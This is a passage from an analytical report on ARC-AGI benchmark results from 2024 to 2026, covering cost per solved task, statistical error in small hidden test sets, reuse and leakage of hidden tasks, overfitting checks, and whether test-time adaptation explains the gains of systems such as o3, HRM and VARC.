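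In 2025 Berman's system switched from Python to rules in plain English. A rule such as "5s stay put and everything else falls" fits in one short sentence, and English can also describe loosely defined shapes better. But a computer can't run an English rule directly, so a model has to apply each one to the demonstration inputs, which uses tokens every time and can go wrong even when the rule is right.

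### o3, before and after release

OpenAI trained o3 to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so it can guess and check within that reasoning, without a separate program. Chollet and colleagues give examples from a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. In one, the model wrote that it needed to "re-examine the box configuration" and went back to try other arrangements.

For the December 2024 test, OpenAI ran a preview version of o3 on each task six times at the low setting and 1,024 times at the high setting, then combined the results. Each attempt averaged about 55,000 tokens, so a task used about 330,000 tokens at the low setting and 57 million at the high one. OpenAI did not publish how it chose the final answers, though the obvious method would be to submit the most frequent ones.

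The preview scored 75.7% and 87.5%. The second score was above the 85% target, but only entries that ran offline within the limits could win the prize. At about $34,000 per task, the 100 tasks would have cost $3.4 million. Chollet and colleagues had estimated that reaching 85% with Greenblatt's kind of search would cost several million dollars, so the two methods may cost about the same at that level.

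OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. It told ARC Prize that the released model was different from the o3 preview, was tuned for chat and other products, and used less compute than the preview at every available setting. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks but had not trained the released model on any ARC data. Nobody has published a test that separates the effects of these changes.

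ARC Prize measured the released model at 60.8% on its high setting, for $0.50 per task. That was 15 points below the preview's score on its low setting, at 1/400 of the cost. OpenAI's o3-pro cost more, at $4.16 per task, but scored only 59.3%. The smaller o4-mini scored 58.7% for $0.41 per task. The preview, which scored 75.7% and 87.5%, was never sold to the public.

### Poetiq's write, run and repair loop

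The company Poetiq built a harness that works with any commercial model it is given. According to The Decoder, the harness has the model write code for the task, runs the code, checks the result and has the model fix the errors. It does this in several independent runs and combines their answers. Greenblatt used a similar method in 2024, but Poetiq has much better models writing the code.

Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per task, and that Poetiq's harness raised this to 54% at $31 per task, about 38 times the cost. The organizers checked Poetiq's result. Poetiq reported about the same accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

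Newer models quickly made the method cheaper. The Decoder reported that Poetiq's system, using GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, reached 75% on the public evaluation set for under $8 per task. That score isn't directly comparable with the 54% because anyone can tune a system to the public tasks.

One critic objected that the harness was specific to ARC and might not help with practical work. Poetiq replied that the ARC solver was specialized but the larger system behind it was for general use. Chollet and colleagues agreed that the harnesses they had seen were domain-specific. They also expected general versions to be built into the commercial models' own services, where users wouldn't see them. In ARC Prize's 2026 results, the leading models score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 under their own names. This fits the prediction but doesn't prove it, since the makers may have trained better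 models instead.

### Cost per solved task

A score ignores cost, and a cost per task ignores how often the answer is right. Dividing one by the other gives the price of a correct answer:

```
cost per solved task = cost per task / share of tasks solved
```

NVARC's cost per solved task is $0.20 / 0.2403, or $0.83. The table lists the same measure for other systems on ARC-AGI-2, including AlexNot, the 2026 program without a neural network. AlexNot's cost comes from Case and Danger.

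| System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 | $57.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| NVARC | 24.03% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| AlexNot (public set) | 13.33% | $0.000035 | $0.00026 |

Ranking the systems by cost per solved task exactly reverses their ranking by score. AlexNot ranks first by a factor of more than 3,000, but the measure is weak because it favours a program that solves a few easy tasks very cheaply. Running AlexNot again wouldn't solve the other 87% of tasks.

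A fairer comparison asks how much a correct answer is worth. If someone pays a fixed amount for each one, a system earns

```
profit per task = value of a correct answer × share solved − cost per task
```

Gemini 3 Pro solves about seven more tasks in a hundred than NVARC and costs 61 cents more per task. Each additional correct answer therefore costs $0.61 / 0.0697, or $8.75, and Gemini is the better choice only if an answer is worth more than that. The same calculation for each neighbouring pair gives the following:

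| Value of a correct answer | Most profitable system |
|---|---|
| Under $1.87 | AlexNot |
| $1.87 to $8.75 | NVARC |
| $8.75 to $21 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| $21 to $176 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Over $176 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness |

Each system in the table is the best choice for some buyer, so whether capped or uncapped systems were better in 2025 depended on how much an answer was worth to the buyer.

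The difference was much smaller in 2026. In July, ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reported that this open-weight Chinese model scored 61.4% on the semi-private tasks at $0.04 per task. That is about 7 cents per solved task, compared with 23 cents for Chen's entry. Chen's entry scores 30 points higher and costs 17 cents more per task, so it is more profitable once a correct answer is worth more than 57 cents. Both score higher than NVARC, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Poetiq's 2025 result, and DeepSeek also costs less than all four.

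### Different hidden tasks

The private and semi-private sets contain different tasks, which matters most for the 2024 tie between scores of 53.5% and 53.6%. Each score comes from 100 tasks. If a system has an even chance of solving each task, its score on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of five points, and the difference between two such systems' scores has a standard deviation of about seven. The 2024 scores are therefore compatible with a real gap of ten points in either direction.

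On the 400 public evaluation tasks, Berman's 2024 system scored 58.5%, while the ARChitects' method from that year's compute-capped contest scored 71.6% at about two cents per task. However, the ARChitects' result came from a version that ran without the contest's time limit, and their method's score fell far more than Berman's on hidden tasks.

For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers matched the sets using human results, so comparing scores across them is safer. In 2025, two systems also have scores on the same semi-private tasks, where NVARC reached 27.64% during the contest and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6%. That gap is 10 points, compared with 13.6 when the scores come from different sets, though NVARC's figure is probably a little high because it is the best of many submissions.

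GPT-6.2 leads Chen by 4.55 points in 2026, or between five and six tasks out of 120. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The commercial models' lead on ARC-AGI-2 is now too small to establish from one score on each set.

ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the strongest models. Ten entries in ARC Prize's list, including Claude Fable 5.2 and four versions of Gemini, have the same score of 98.5%. They may all be failing on the same one or two tasks.

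### Price and computing power

The cost of a commercial model depends on what its owner charges, which can change while the computing stays the same. The o3 preview is the extreme case. ARC Prize first put its low setting at about $20 per task, using the prices of OpenAI's earlier model o1, and later put the same run at $200, using those of o1-pro. This raised the cost of the 100 hidden tasks from about $2,000, well within the $10,000 limit on uncapped entries, to about $20,000, twice the limit.

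Model owners also cut prices. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The price of input that the model has recently processed fell 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. A system that sends the same long prompt many times, as Poetiq's loop does, would have become much cheaper to run without any change to its design.

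The contest's cost per task is uncertain. Dividing the $50 machine cost by all 240 hidden tasks gives $0.21 per task, but ARC Prize describes the contest budget on its leaderboard as $50 for 120 evaluation tasks, or $0.42 each. The higher figure would double the cost per solved task of every 2025 and 2026 entry, though NVARC would still be cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5.

For the same money, a capped entry can generate at least four times as many tokens as a user could buy from a commercial model, but they come from a weaker model. Nguyen and Trinh estimate that the contest machine can produce about 21 million tokens with Qwen3.8-27B in twelve hours, or about 88,000 per task. At $40 per million tokens, $0.21 buys 5,250 tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra, and it buys 21,000 from the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

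The number of tokens a model uses also varies widely with its setting. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 to solve it. An average cost per task therefore includes a lot of reasoning on puzzles that didn't need it, and a system that could distinguish easy tasks from hard ones would look much more efficient.

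DeepSeek's result also shows that a capped entry can cost more than a frontier system. DeepSeek cost $0.04 per task, a fifth of the per-task cost of a contest run, and scored 61.4%, above the 56.67% that Nguyen and Trinh reached on the same tasks. A company serving thousands of users at once can keep its processors full and run them more efficiently than a team that gets four older processors for twelve hours. The contest restricts memory, time and access to closed models, and a dollar figure captures those limits only roughly.

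### Costs before the run

The capped figures exclude the training that teams do before a run. NVIDIA also left out this training when it announced that NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model had outperformed far larger and more expensive models. It had outperformed many such models, but Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored higher.

A company that sells a commercial model hopes to recover its training costs from what it charges per token. A user who pays $2.20 for a task is therefore also paying for part of the training, unless the company is selling below cost. A contest team that downloads an open model pays nothing towards that model's training. Comparing $0.20 with $2.20 therefore overstates the capped entry's cost advantage by an amount nobody outside the companies can calculate.

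The cost of training is public for a few systems. Vakde spent 67 cents on training a network and generating its answers, which solved 44% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks at about $0.004 per solved task. The released o3 solved 61% of the semi-private tasks at $0.82 per solved task, not counting OpenAI's training costs. But Vakde's network can only solve ARC puzzles, whereas o3's training also gave it its other abilities. If a company spreads its training costs over billions of questions, the share for one ARC task is tiny.

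### Was massive compute unnecessary?

Because of the near-tie in 2024, the organizers suggested that better algorithms might beat ARC-AGI without massive compute. But the two scores came from different methods, so they couldn't show how much one method gains from more compute. The o3 preview allowed a direct comparison because the same model was tested on the same tasks at two compute settings. Using 172 times as much compute raised its score from 75.7% to 87.5%, which roughly halved the number of unsolved tasks. The gain was poor, at about 1.6 points per doubling of compute, but as of December 2024 no system had passed 85% without massive compute.

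The 2025 results also went against the inference, since the best uncapped system scored more than twice as high as NVARC at about 150 times the cost. In their January 2026 report on that contest, Chollet and colleagues distinguished an accuracy gap, the distance to 85% at any price, from an efficiency gap, the distance to reaching 85% cheaply. They thought that engineering could close the accuracy gap, but that closing the efficiency gap needed fundamental science and new ideas.

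Four teams closed the efficiency gap within eleven months, so the conclusion drawn in 2024 held for the compute used during the run. Results from Qwen3.8-27B also support it. Nguyen and Trinh's lightly retrained version did as well under the compute limits as the original did in ARC Prize's test without limits.

The organizers' 2024 explanation, better algorithms, is only partly right. Nguyen and Trinh's progress also depended on open models that companies had trained with large budgets. The claim that small-scale computing beat ARC-AGI-2 therefore leaves out much of the computing, which took place before the contest.

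The 76-million-parameter network of 2026 is the best evidence that large budgets may be unnecessary even for work done before the run. Faisal reports a leaderboard score of 35.69% for it, two points below what Claude Opus 4.5 had scored on the semi-private tasks a year earlier. That is still far below 85%. If the network's practice puzzles came from large language models, as NVARC's did, its score also depends partly on the training of those models.

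## How far can the hidden-test scores be trusted?

Private-set scores from 2025 and 2026 are accurate to within roughly five to eight points. Scores from 2020 to 2024 are less certain, because every contest in those years ranked its entries on the same 100 tasks. Commercial models have learned a lot about ARC from public material, and nobody knows how many points that adds to their scores.

### One hundred tasks for four contests

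In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants had by then received about 10,000 scores on the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which had not changed since 2019. Entrants could learn a little about the hidden tasks from each score. The estimate may be low, since the 2024 contest alone drew 17,789 entries, though some presumably crashed and received no score.

A team can learn about the hidden tasks from its scores without seeing the tasks or breaking any rules. For example, a team that suspects some tasks involve falling cells could submit its program twice, the second time with the falling-cells routine switched off. If the score drops by two points, the routine was solving about two hidden tasks, and more work on gravity might raise the score further. Most teams never plan anything like this, but they keep the changes that raise their score and drop the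 others, which has a similar effect over thousands of entries.

The organizers also complain about what the tasks measure. Because the search programs of 2020 had together solved 49% of the tasks, Chollet and colleagues concluded that a large part of the set carries no useful signal about progress towards AGI. On that view, only the other 51 tasks matter. The ARChitects' 53.5% in 2024 means they solved at least four or five of those, but the total doesn't show how many more. The 85% target was less affected by this problem, since reaching it required solving at least 36 of the 51.

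The one direct check on whether reuse inflated the scores comes from the ARChitects' program, which scored 56% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Those tasks had never been used to rank contest entries, so the program's score should have dropped if the team had fitted it closely to the private tasks. Instead, it rose slightly. The check shows no sign of serious inflation in the winning entry, but it is weak, because chance differences between two sets of 100 tasks are often as large as seven points and the organizers suspected that the sets were not equally hard. MindsAI, which scored two points higher than the ARChitects on the private tasks, did not publish its program, so nobody outside the team could run the same check on it.

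### How much of a score is luck?

The hidden tasks are a small sample of all the puzzles the organizers could have written. A system that would solve half of all such puzzles might happen to solve 45 or 56 of a particular hundred. The usual measure of this scatter is the standard error:

```
standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

If a system would solve 50% of such tasks in the long run, the standard error of its score is 5.0 percentage points on 100 tasks and 4.6 on 120. The move to 120 tasks with ARC-AGI-2 therefore reduced the error very little. Halving the 100-task error would have taken 400 tasks.

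A score falls within two standard errors of the long-run figure about 95% of the time. For the three contest winners, a slightly more exact version of that calculation gives these ranges:

| Winner | Score | Tasks | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the ARChitects, 2024 | 53.5% | 100 | 5.0 points | 44% to 63% |
| NVARC, 2025 | 24.03% | 120 | 3.9 points | 17% to 32% |
| Fields Model, 2026 | 91.25% | 120 | 2.6 points | 85% to 95% |

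Small differences in rank mean little with so few tasks. MindsAI and the ARChitects finished two tasks apart in 2024, and fourth and fifth place in 2025 were a sixth of one task apart. When the organizers opened their leaderboard for commercial models in 2024, they offered to reimburse part of the cost of verifying any claim that beat the record by at least 1%, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. If 1% means one percentage point, that margin is a fifth of the standard error, so a system could beat the record by that much without being better than the previous holder.

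Luck grows when someone picks the best of many results. Suppose many programs each have an even chance of solving any task, and succeed or fail independently of one another. The best score among them would average:

| Number of equally good programs | Best score on 100 tasks | Best score on 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 57% |
| 100 | 62% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 67% |

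With 10,000 scores reported on the old private set, the record could be almost 20 points too high in the worst case. The real error must be far smaller, because contest entries are mostly versions of a few programs and solve mostly the same tasks. Nguyen and Trinh found that repeated runs of NVARC's model typically differed by about two points. If that is the standard deviation, the best of ten runs would be expected to score about three points above the average, and the best of 100 about five.

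### The drop after 2025

Since 2025, the organizers have addressed this by showing live scores on the semi-private set and scoring entries on the private set only once, after the contest closes. Chollet and colleagues also changed how Kaggle reports scores to make it harder to extract information from them, but did not describe the changes.

Luck in picking the best version now stays behind on the semi-private set, so the fall from a team's best live score to its private score gives an idea of how much that luck was worth. Of the five prize-winners in 2025, the four with a known live score all fell:

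| Team | Drop in points | Drop in tasks | Share of the live score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 3.6 | 4.3 | 13% |
| the ARChitects | 5.1 | 6.2 | 24% |
| MindsAI | 2.8 | 3.3 | 18% |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 5.4 | 6.5 | 45% |

The average drop is 4.2 points, about what picking the best of several submissions should produce. The ARChitects, for example, submitted their diffusion model 17 times. If those 17 versions had been equally good, and their scores had varied with a standard deviation of two points, the best would have beaten the average by about 3.6 points. Some versions were surely better than others, so luck probably accounts for less than 3.6 points.

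The private tasks may also be slightly harder for programs than the semi-private ones, which would explain the table just as well. The organizers matched the two sets on human accuracy, but people and programs often find different tasks hard. No single drop is remarkable, since chance alone typically produces a difference of four to six points between two sets of 120 tasks at these score levels. Running the published programs several times on both sets would separate a difference in difficulty from selection luck, because only the difference in difficulty would persist.

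Barbadillo's 45% loss looks like the clearest case of a lucky live score. In April 2025, Barbadillo's lightly modified copy of the ARChitects' 2024 program scored 11.94%, becoming the first entry in the contest to pass 10%. Barbadillo did not improve on that score in the remaining six months, but spent most of that time on a program-writing system that solved none of the hidden tasks, so few later entries had a real chance of beating it.

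### Did the 2026 contest reuse the private tasks?

The 2026 competition almost certainly reused the hidden tasks from 2025. ARC Prize's 2026 rules set the goal at 85% on the ARC-AGI-2 private evaluation set and mention no new tasks. Case and Danger, who entered that year, count 240 hidden tasks on Kaggle, the same number as in 2025.

This reuse is much milder than the reuse of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Teams in 2025 learned their private scores only after their last submission, so they could not use those scores to choose between versions. A team that returned in 2026 knew roughly how its old program had done on the private tasks, which gave it very little to tune a new program on.

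Chen's 91.25% is probably still a little high, because it is the highest of several strong scores. If all four teams above 85% had the same long-run rate of 88%, the best of their four scores would average about 91%. Faisal gives no exact scores for the other three, so we can't tell how far ahead Chen was.

Neither luck nor selection can explain the main result, a rise from 24% to 91%, because the best of 10,000 independent programs at NVARC's level would score about 40%.

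Live scores on ARC-AGI-2 should be trusted less than private ones. The semi-private set served as the leaderboard for 15,154 entries in 2025 and for an unknown share of the 98,208 entries to the two 2026 contests. Entrants have probably now received more scores from it than they did from the old private set in four contests. Several of the best-documented 2026 results come from this set, including Nguyen and Trinh's 56.67% and the 76-million-parameter network's 35.69%. If scores drop as they did in 2025, the private scores for these entries would be three to five points lower. Chen's live score would show whether the drop happened again, but Faisal does not report it.

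### Sending hidden tasks to commercial models

The semi-private tasks also pass through the servers of the companies whose models the organizers test. ARC Prize requires every provider to accept a zero-data-retention agreement, which bars it from storing the tasks. ARC Prize still acknowledges that some of the material could leak over time. It often tests one model at several reasoning levels, and each test sends the tasks again.

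A request contains the demonstration pairs and the test input but not the correct output, so a company that kept the tasks would not have the answers. It could work them out without much difficulty, since ordinary people can solve the tasks.

ARC Prize takes other precautions:

- It does not give models web search during a test, because a search query could carry a task onto the internet.
- It reads the code of outside submissions to make sure that they don't record tasks or contact unknown services.
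- It gives its sponsors, which include AI companies, no access to the hidden tasks.
- It can remove a result and ban a company that targets the hidden sets.

Three outside academics review the testing policy but not each result. Outsiders cannot check that a company deleted the test tasks it received, so trust in the scores depends partly on contracts and goodwill. As a further safeguard, ARC Prize releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, before the old tasks have been exposed too much.

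ARC Prize currently verifies only a few outside systems, partly to limit exposure of the hidden tasks, so most impressive claims from small teams now rest on public tasks. For example, in February 2026 the AI company Imbue (2026) reported 95% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. Its method starts with one program for a task and has a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrite it repeatedly, building on the versions that fit best. Imbue submitted the system for a test on the semi-private tasks, but the organizers had put new community submissions on hold.

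### Comparing public and hidden scores

The organizers' main test for overfitting is the gap between a system's public and semi-private scores, with a limit of ten points in 2024. Most of the systems on that year's leaderboard for commercial models passed, as Chollet and colleagues report:

| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 |
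| o1-preview | 21% | 18% | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

Only the system from Akyürek and colleagues failed the test, with a gap of 15 points, and the organizers kept it on the board. The last two rows show a weakness in this test. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 scored nearly twice as high on the public tasks as on the hidden ones, but a system that scores under 10% on the public tasks can't score more than ten points lower on the hidden ones.

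ARC Prize now limits the gap between a system's scores on the two sets to 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-2 limit is the tightest because the organizers matched its sets most closely, but it is too tight for the number of tasks. If a system's long-run success rate is 50% on both sets, its two scores will differ by more than three points about 64% of the time by chance alone. At a success rate of 90%, this happens about 44% of the time. Matching the sets for difficulty should reduce these figures somewhat, but a system can still easily exceed the limit without any overfitting.

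Under the same policy, a shrinking gap between public and semi-private scores is also a warning. The public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 are easier, so systems should score higher on them. If newer systems start doing equally well on both sets, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This check can't work for ARC-AGI-2, where the expected gap was close to zero from the start. A leak there would show up only as a semi-private score above the public one.

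A model's general familiarity with ARC puzzles raises both scores without changing the gap between them, so neither version of the test can detect it.

### Gemini 3 and the colour codes

When the organizers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025, they found a sign that it was already familiar with ARC. Their software gives a model the grids as lists of whole numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. Yet the model's reasoning on one task included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." In the standard ARC display, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

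The number 3 has no natural link to green, and even a model that knew the ten colours, but not their order, would match both digits correctly only one time in 90. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model had learned from enough ARC data to recognize the puzzles from their format alone. They believe this is helping models overfit both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and they say they can't tell whether it happened by accident or on purpose.

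The quotation is strong evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC material, but much weaker evidence that this exposure raised its score. The colour codes appear wherever people write about or display ARC tasks, and a model can learn them without learning to solve the tasks. The quotation also doesn't suggest that the model had seen the hidden tasks, because public tasks use the same codes.

The organizers blame knowledge overfitting, which becomes possible when the public and hidden tasks are too similar. They matched the ARC-AGI-2 sets closely so that scores would be comparable, but this similarity also makes the hidden tasks easier to prepare for.

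### What is familiarity with ARC worth?

The best reply to the organizers' worry is that every hidden task still has its own rule. A model that knows 3 means green must still work out from two or three examples what happens to the green cells. Chollet and colleagues partly accept this, describing the newer reasoning models as showing a real but limited ability to handle tasks somewhat beyond what they know.

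Some overlap between the sets is also deliberate. The public training tasks exist to teach the basic concepts that the hidden tasks combine, and Vakde observes that the training set contains every concept needed in the evaluation set. People already know these concepts, so a model that learns them from the public puzzles is using those puzzles as intended. It is harder to say how much practice is fair when a team like NVARC can use more than 100,000 synthetic puzzles.

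Practice on ARC-like material doesn't guarantee a better score. In 2025 Barbadillo wrote 32 generators that could produce unlimited puzzles from about 40 basic functions and trained models on them, but the models solved none of the real ARC tasks. Barbadillo blamed a lack of variety in the puzzles. Practice therefore helps only if the material is varied, which is easier for a large company to arrange than for one contestant.

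OpenAI's o3 preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on some of its public tasks, but the released o3 solved less than 5% of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark introduced in 2025. Nobody can say how much of this drop came from lost familiarity with the tasks, because the two models differed and the new tasks were deliberately harder.

Chollet and colleagues write that they can't quantify the effect. One experiment that would help is to disguise the puzzles, for example by replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols, and see whether a model's score falls. Another is to write new tasks after a model's training has ended, use human testers to match their difficulty to the old ones, and compare the model's scores on both sets. The second experiment is more expensive but would also reveal leaks.

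The same uncertainty applies to the offline contest. Running entries without internet access and scoring them once on private tasks guards against leaks and lucky selection, but an open model may have learned from public ARC material before a team downloaded it. Chen's code is public, so anyone who writes a fresh set of matched tasks can measure how much of the 91.25% carries over to them.

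## Did test-time adaptation mark a break with static inference?

Models that answer ARC puzzles in one pass with fixed weights still do very badly, so the organizers were right that static inference had failed on this benchmark. Their explanation for why other systems do better is less clearly right. Adapting to each puzzle accounts for much of the gain, but earlier training on other puzzles contributes about as much in the best small networks. The organizers also came to define adaptation so broadly that it covers nearly every method that has worked.

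### What the organizers claimed

In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues wrote that all the top transduction systems trained at test time and that no static one scored above 11%. That figure probably covers only contest entries, because the same report lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted directly, at 14% on the semi-private tasks. The ceiling was slightly higher than 11%, since Cole and Osman later measured 13% for a MindsAI model that used voting without test-time training.

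After OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) proposed an explanation. In this account, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs learned from text, and responds to a prompt by retrieving one and applying it. A new puzzle requires combining several of them into a new program. ARC Prize thought o3 did this by searching through possible chains of reasoning, and called the result a "qualitative shift" that more compute could not have produced in GPT-4. A year later, ARC Prize called reasoning systems a new technology on a par with the invention of large language models.

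In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues grouped these methods under one name, refinement loops. A refinement loop repeatedly turns a program, or a version of a model, into a slightly better one, guided by a feedback signal. They include the following methods:

| Method | What changes during the task | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training (the ARChitects, NVARC) | The model's weights | Errors on the demonstration outputs |
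| Small networks trained from scratch (TRM, CompressARC) | The network's weights | Errors on the demonstration outputs |
| Evolving programs (Berman, Pang) | A candidate program | Whether it reproduces the demonstration outputs |
| Long chains of thought (o3, Gemini 3) | The text written so far | The model's own checks, or a verifier model |

Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Models that answer new puzzles in one pass with fixed weights fail.
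2. The same models do much better if something can change while they work on a puzzle.
3. The gain comes from that change, and not just from more ARC-like training data or more compute.
4. Long reasoning with fixed weights is a change of the same kind, so o3 belongs with test-time training.

### Do models still fail when they answer in one pass?

Results from the small networks released as *arc tiny transformer models* show how little ordinary training helps. Each network gave one answer per puzzle on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. A network with 50 million parameters scored 0.75% after training on 100 million tokens, 9.0% after 3 billion and 8.5% after 3.4 billion. One with nearly nine times as many parameters scored 9.25% after only 0.8 billion tokens and might have improved with more.

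Larger language models do better. Before any test-time training, Akyürek and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model solved 36% of their 80 test tasks, while their 1-billion-parameter model solved 5%. The larger size therefore added 31 points, more than the 24 points that test-time training added to the smaller model's score. But the larger model scored only 18.3% on all 400 public tasks, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. Akyürek and colleagues also warn that the public tasks may have been in the original training data of Llama 3, the underlying model.

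Static inference still fails on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde notes that base models, which have had no training in long reasoning, score in single digits. ARC Prize's own examples of single-shot models, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, date from early 2025. In a newer comparison, the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% with reasoning on and 1.5% when ARC Prize switched it off, using the same weights. Nguyen and Trinh tried training the model to answer directly, but this barely helped, so lack of practice doesn't explain the drop.

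More reasoning adds little beyond a certain point. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at the maximum reasoning setting and 88.3% at the next one down. So scores rise sharply between no reasoning and a lot of it, then only slightly, which is roughly what a real break would look like.

### Does the same model do better when it adapts?

All four comparisons with and without test-time training in the section on the 2024 winners showed gains of 22 to 26 points. On all 400 public tasks, test-time training raised the score of Akyürek and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model from 18.3% to 47.1%. Their method also changed which puzzles Li, Hu and colleagues' grid-predicting model could solve. Of the tasks that the latter team's program-writing model could solve, the grid-predicting model solved 42.2% before the method was applied and 73.5% afterwards. Training on a puzzle's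 own examples seems to give a grid-predicting model some of the precision that programs have.

Some comparisons exaggerate the effect because they change several things at once. The 50-million-parameter network scored 9.0% with one answer and 47.75% after test-time training, but the higher score also relied on voting over 128 altered copies and allowed two attempts. Cole and Osman measured voting and test-time training separately, and training accounted for most of their gain.

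The method helps less outside ARC. Akyürek and colleagues tried it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly language-based tasks, with ten examples of each. Overall accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%, but accuracy on one task, evaluating logical expressions, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. They suspect the gains are largest on tasks that differ from what the model saw in training. That fits the organizers' theory, since a model that already knows how to do a task has less need to adapt.

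### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network of 27 million parameters. It has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, a design they said was inspired by the brain. They reported 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. The paper drew millions of views on social media. When the organizers tested the model, it scored 32% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2.

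HRM also has an outer loop, which the paper said much less about. The network drafts an answer, decides whether to stop, and if not, feeds the draft back in and revises it, for up to 16 rounds. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), the organizers changed one part at a time and measured the score on the public tasks:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | About 5 points lower |
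| Use two rounds instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Use eight rounds instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train with 16 rounds but answer in one | Over 15 points higher than training with one round |
| Train on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The architecture that made HRM famous therefore added about five points over a transformer that the organizers had not tuned, while the outer loop added far more.

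The loop helped mostly by making the network learn better, rather than by improving its answers. A network trained with 16 rounds did well even when it answered in a single round, and further rounds when answering added less. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found something similar in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), HRM's smaller successor, which got most of its score from the first step of its recursion. Both networks do most of their adapting during training, when they learn from the demonstration pairs of the puzzles they will have to solve.

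ARC Prize concluded that HRM is a form of test-time training, in which training stores a small program for each puzzle in the network's weights. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues went further and described HRM and TRM as networks that start from scratch on one task and learn only from its examples. That is true of CompressARC, but it doesn't fit ARC Prize's own findings about HRM, which trains on 960 tasks together and scores ten points lower when trained on only 400 of them.

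### Adaptation or more training data?

Commercial models are poor evidence on this question because nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on. Networks trained from scratch on published puzzles avoid this problem.

The strongest of these is VARC, from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* by Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025). It treats a puzzle as a picture to be turned into another picture. The program enlarges the grid by a random factor, places it at a random position on a canvas of 64 by 64 cells, and passes it to an 18-million-parameter network of a type common in image recognition. As in Vakde's network, each puzzle has its own list of learned numbers, here called a task token, which the network receives with the test input instead of the demonstration pairs.

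For a new puzzle, the token starts random. The program trains the token and the network on altered copies of the demonstration pairs, which takes about 70 seconds on one graphics processor. It then predicts the answer from 510 differently placed and scaled views and submits the two grids it predicted most often. VARC solved 54.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. A combination of two networks, each adapted four times, solved 60.4%, about the same as the average person's 60.2%. On ARC-AGI-2, VARC scored 8.3% and the combination scored 11.1%.

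When Hu and colleagues removed VARC's earlier training on other puzzles, its score fell from 54.5% to 26.4%. Removing the features that make the network treat grids as pictures, such as random scaling and two-dimensional positions, lowered the score by almost as much, 27.7 points. Removing the adaptation would be uninformative, because it would leave VARC with a random token that contains no information about the rule.

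Other researchers have run the same kind of test. All of these scores are for the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks:

| System | Trained only on the puzzle it must solve | Also trained on other puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | – |
| Vakde's network | 20% | 44% |
| TRM, tested by Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck | 19.6% | 37.5% |
| VARC, tested by Hu and colleagues | 26.4% | 54.5% |
| VARC, tested by Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck | 35.5% | 40.0% |

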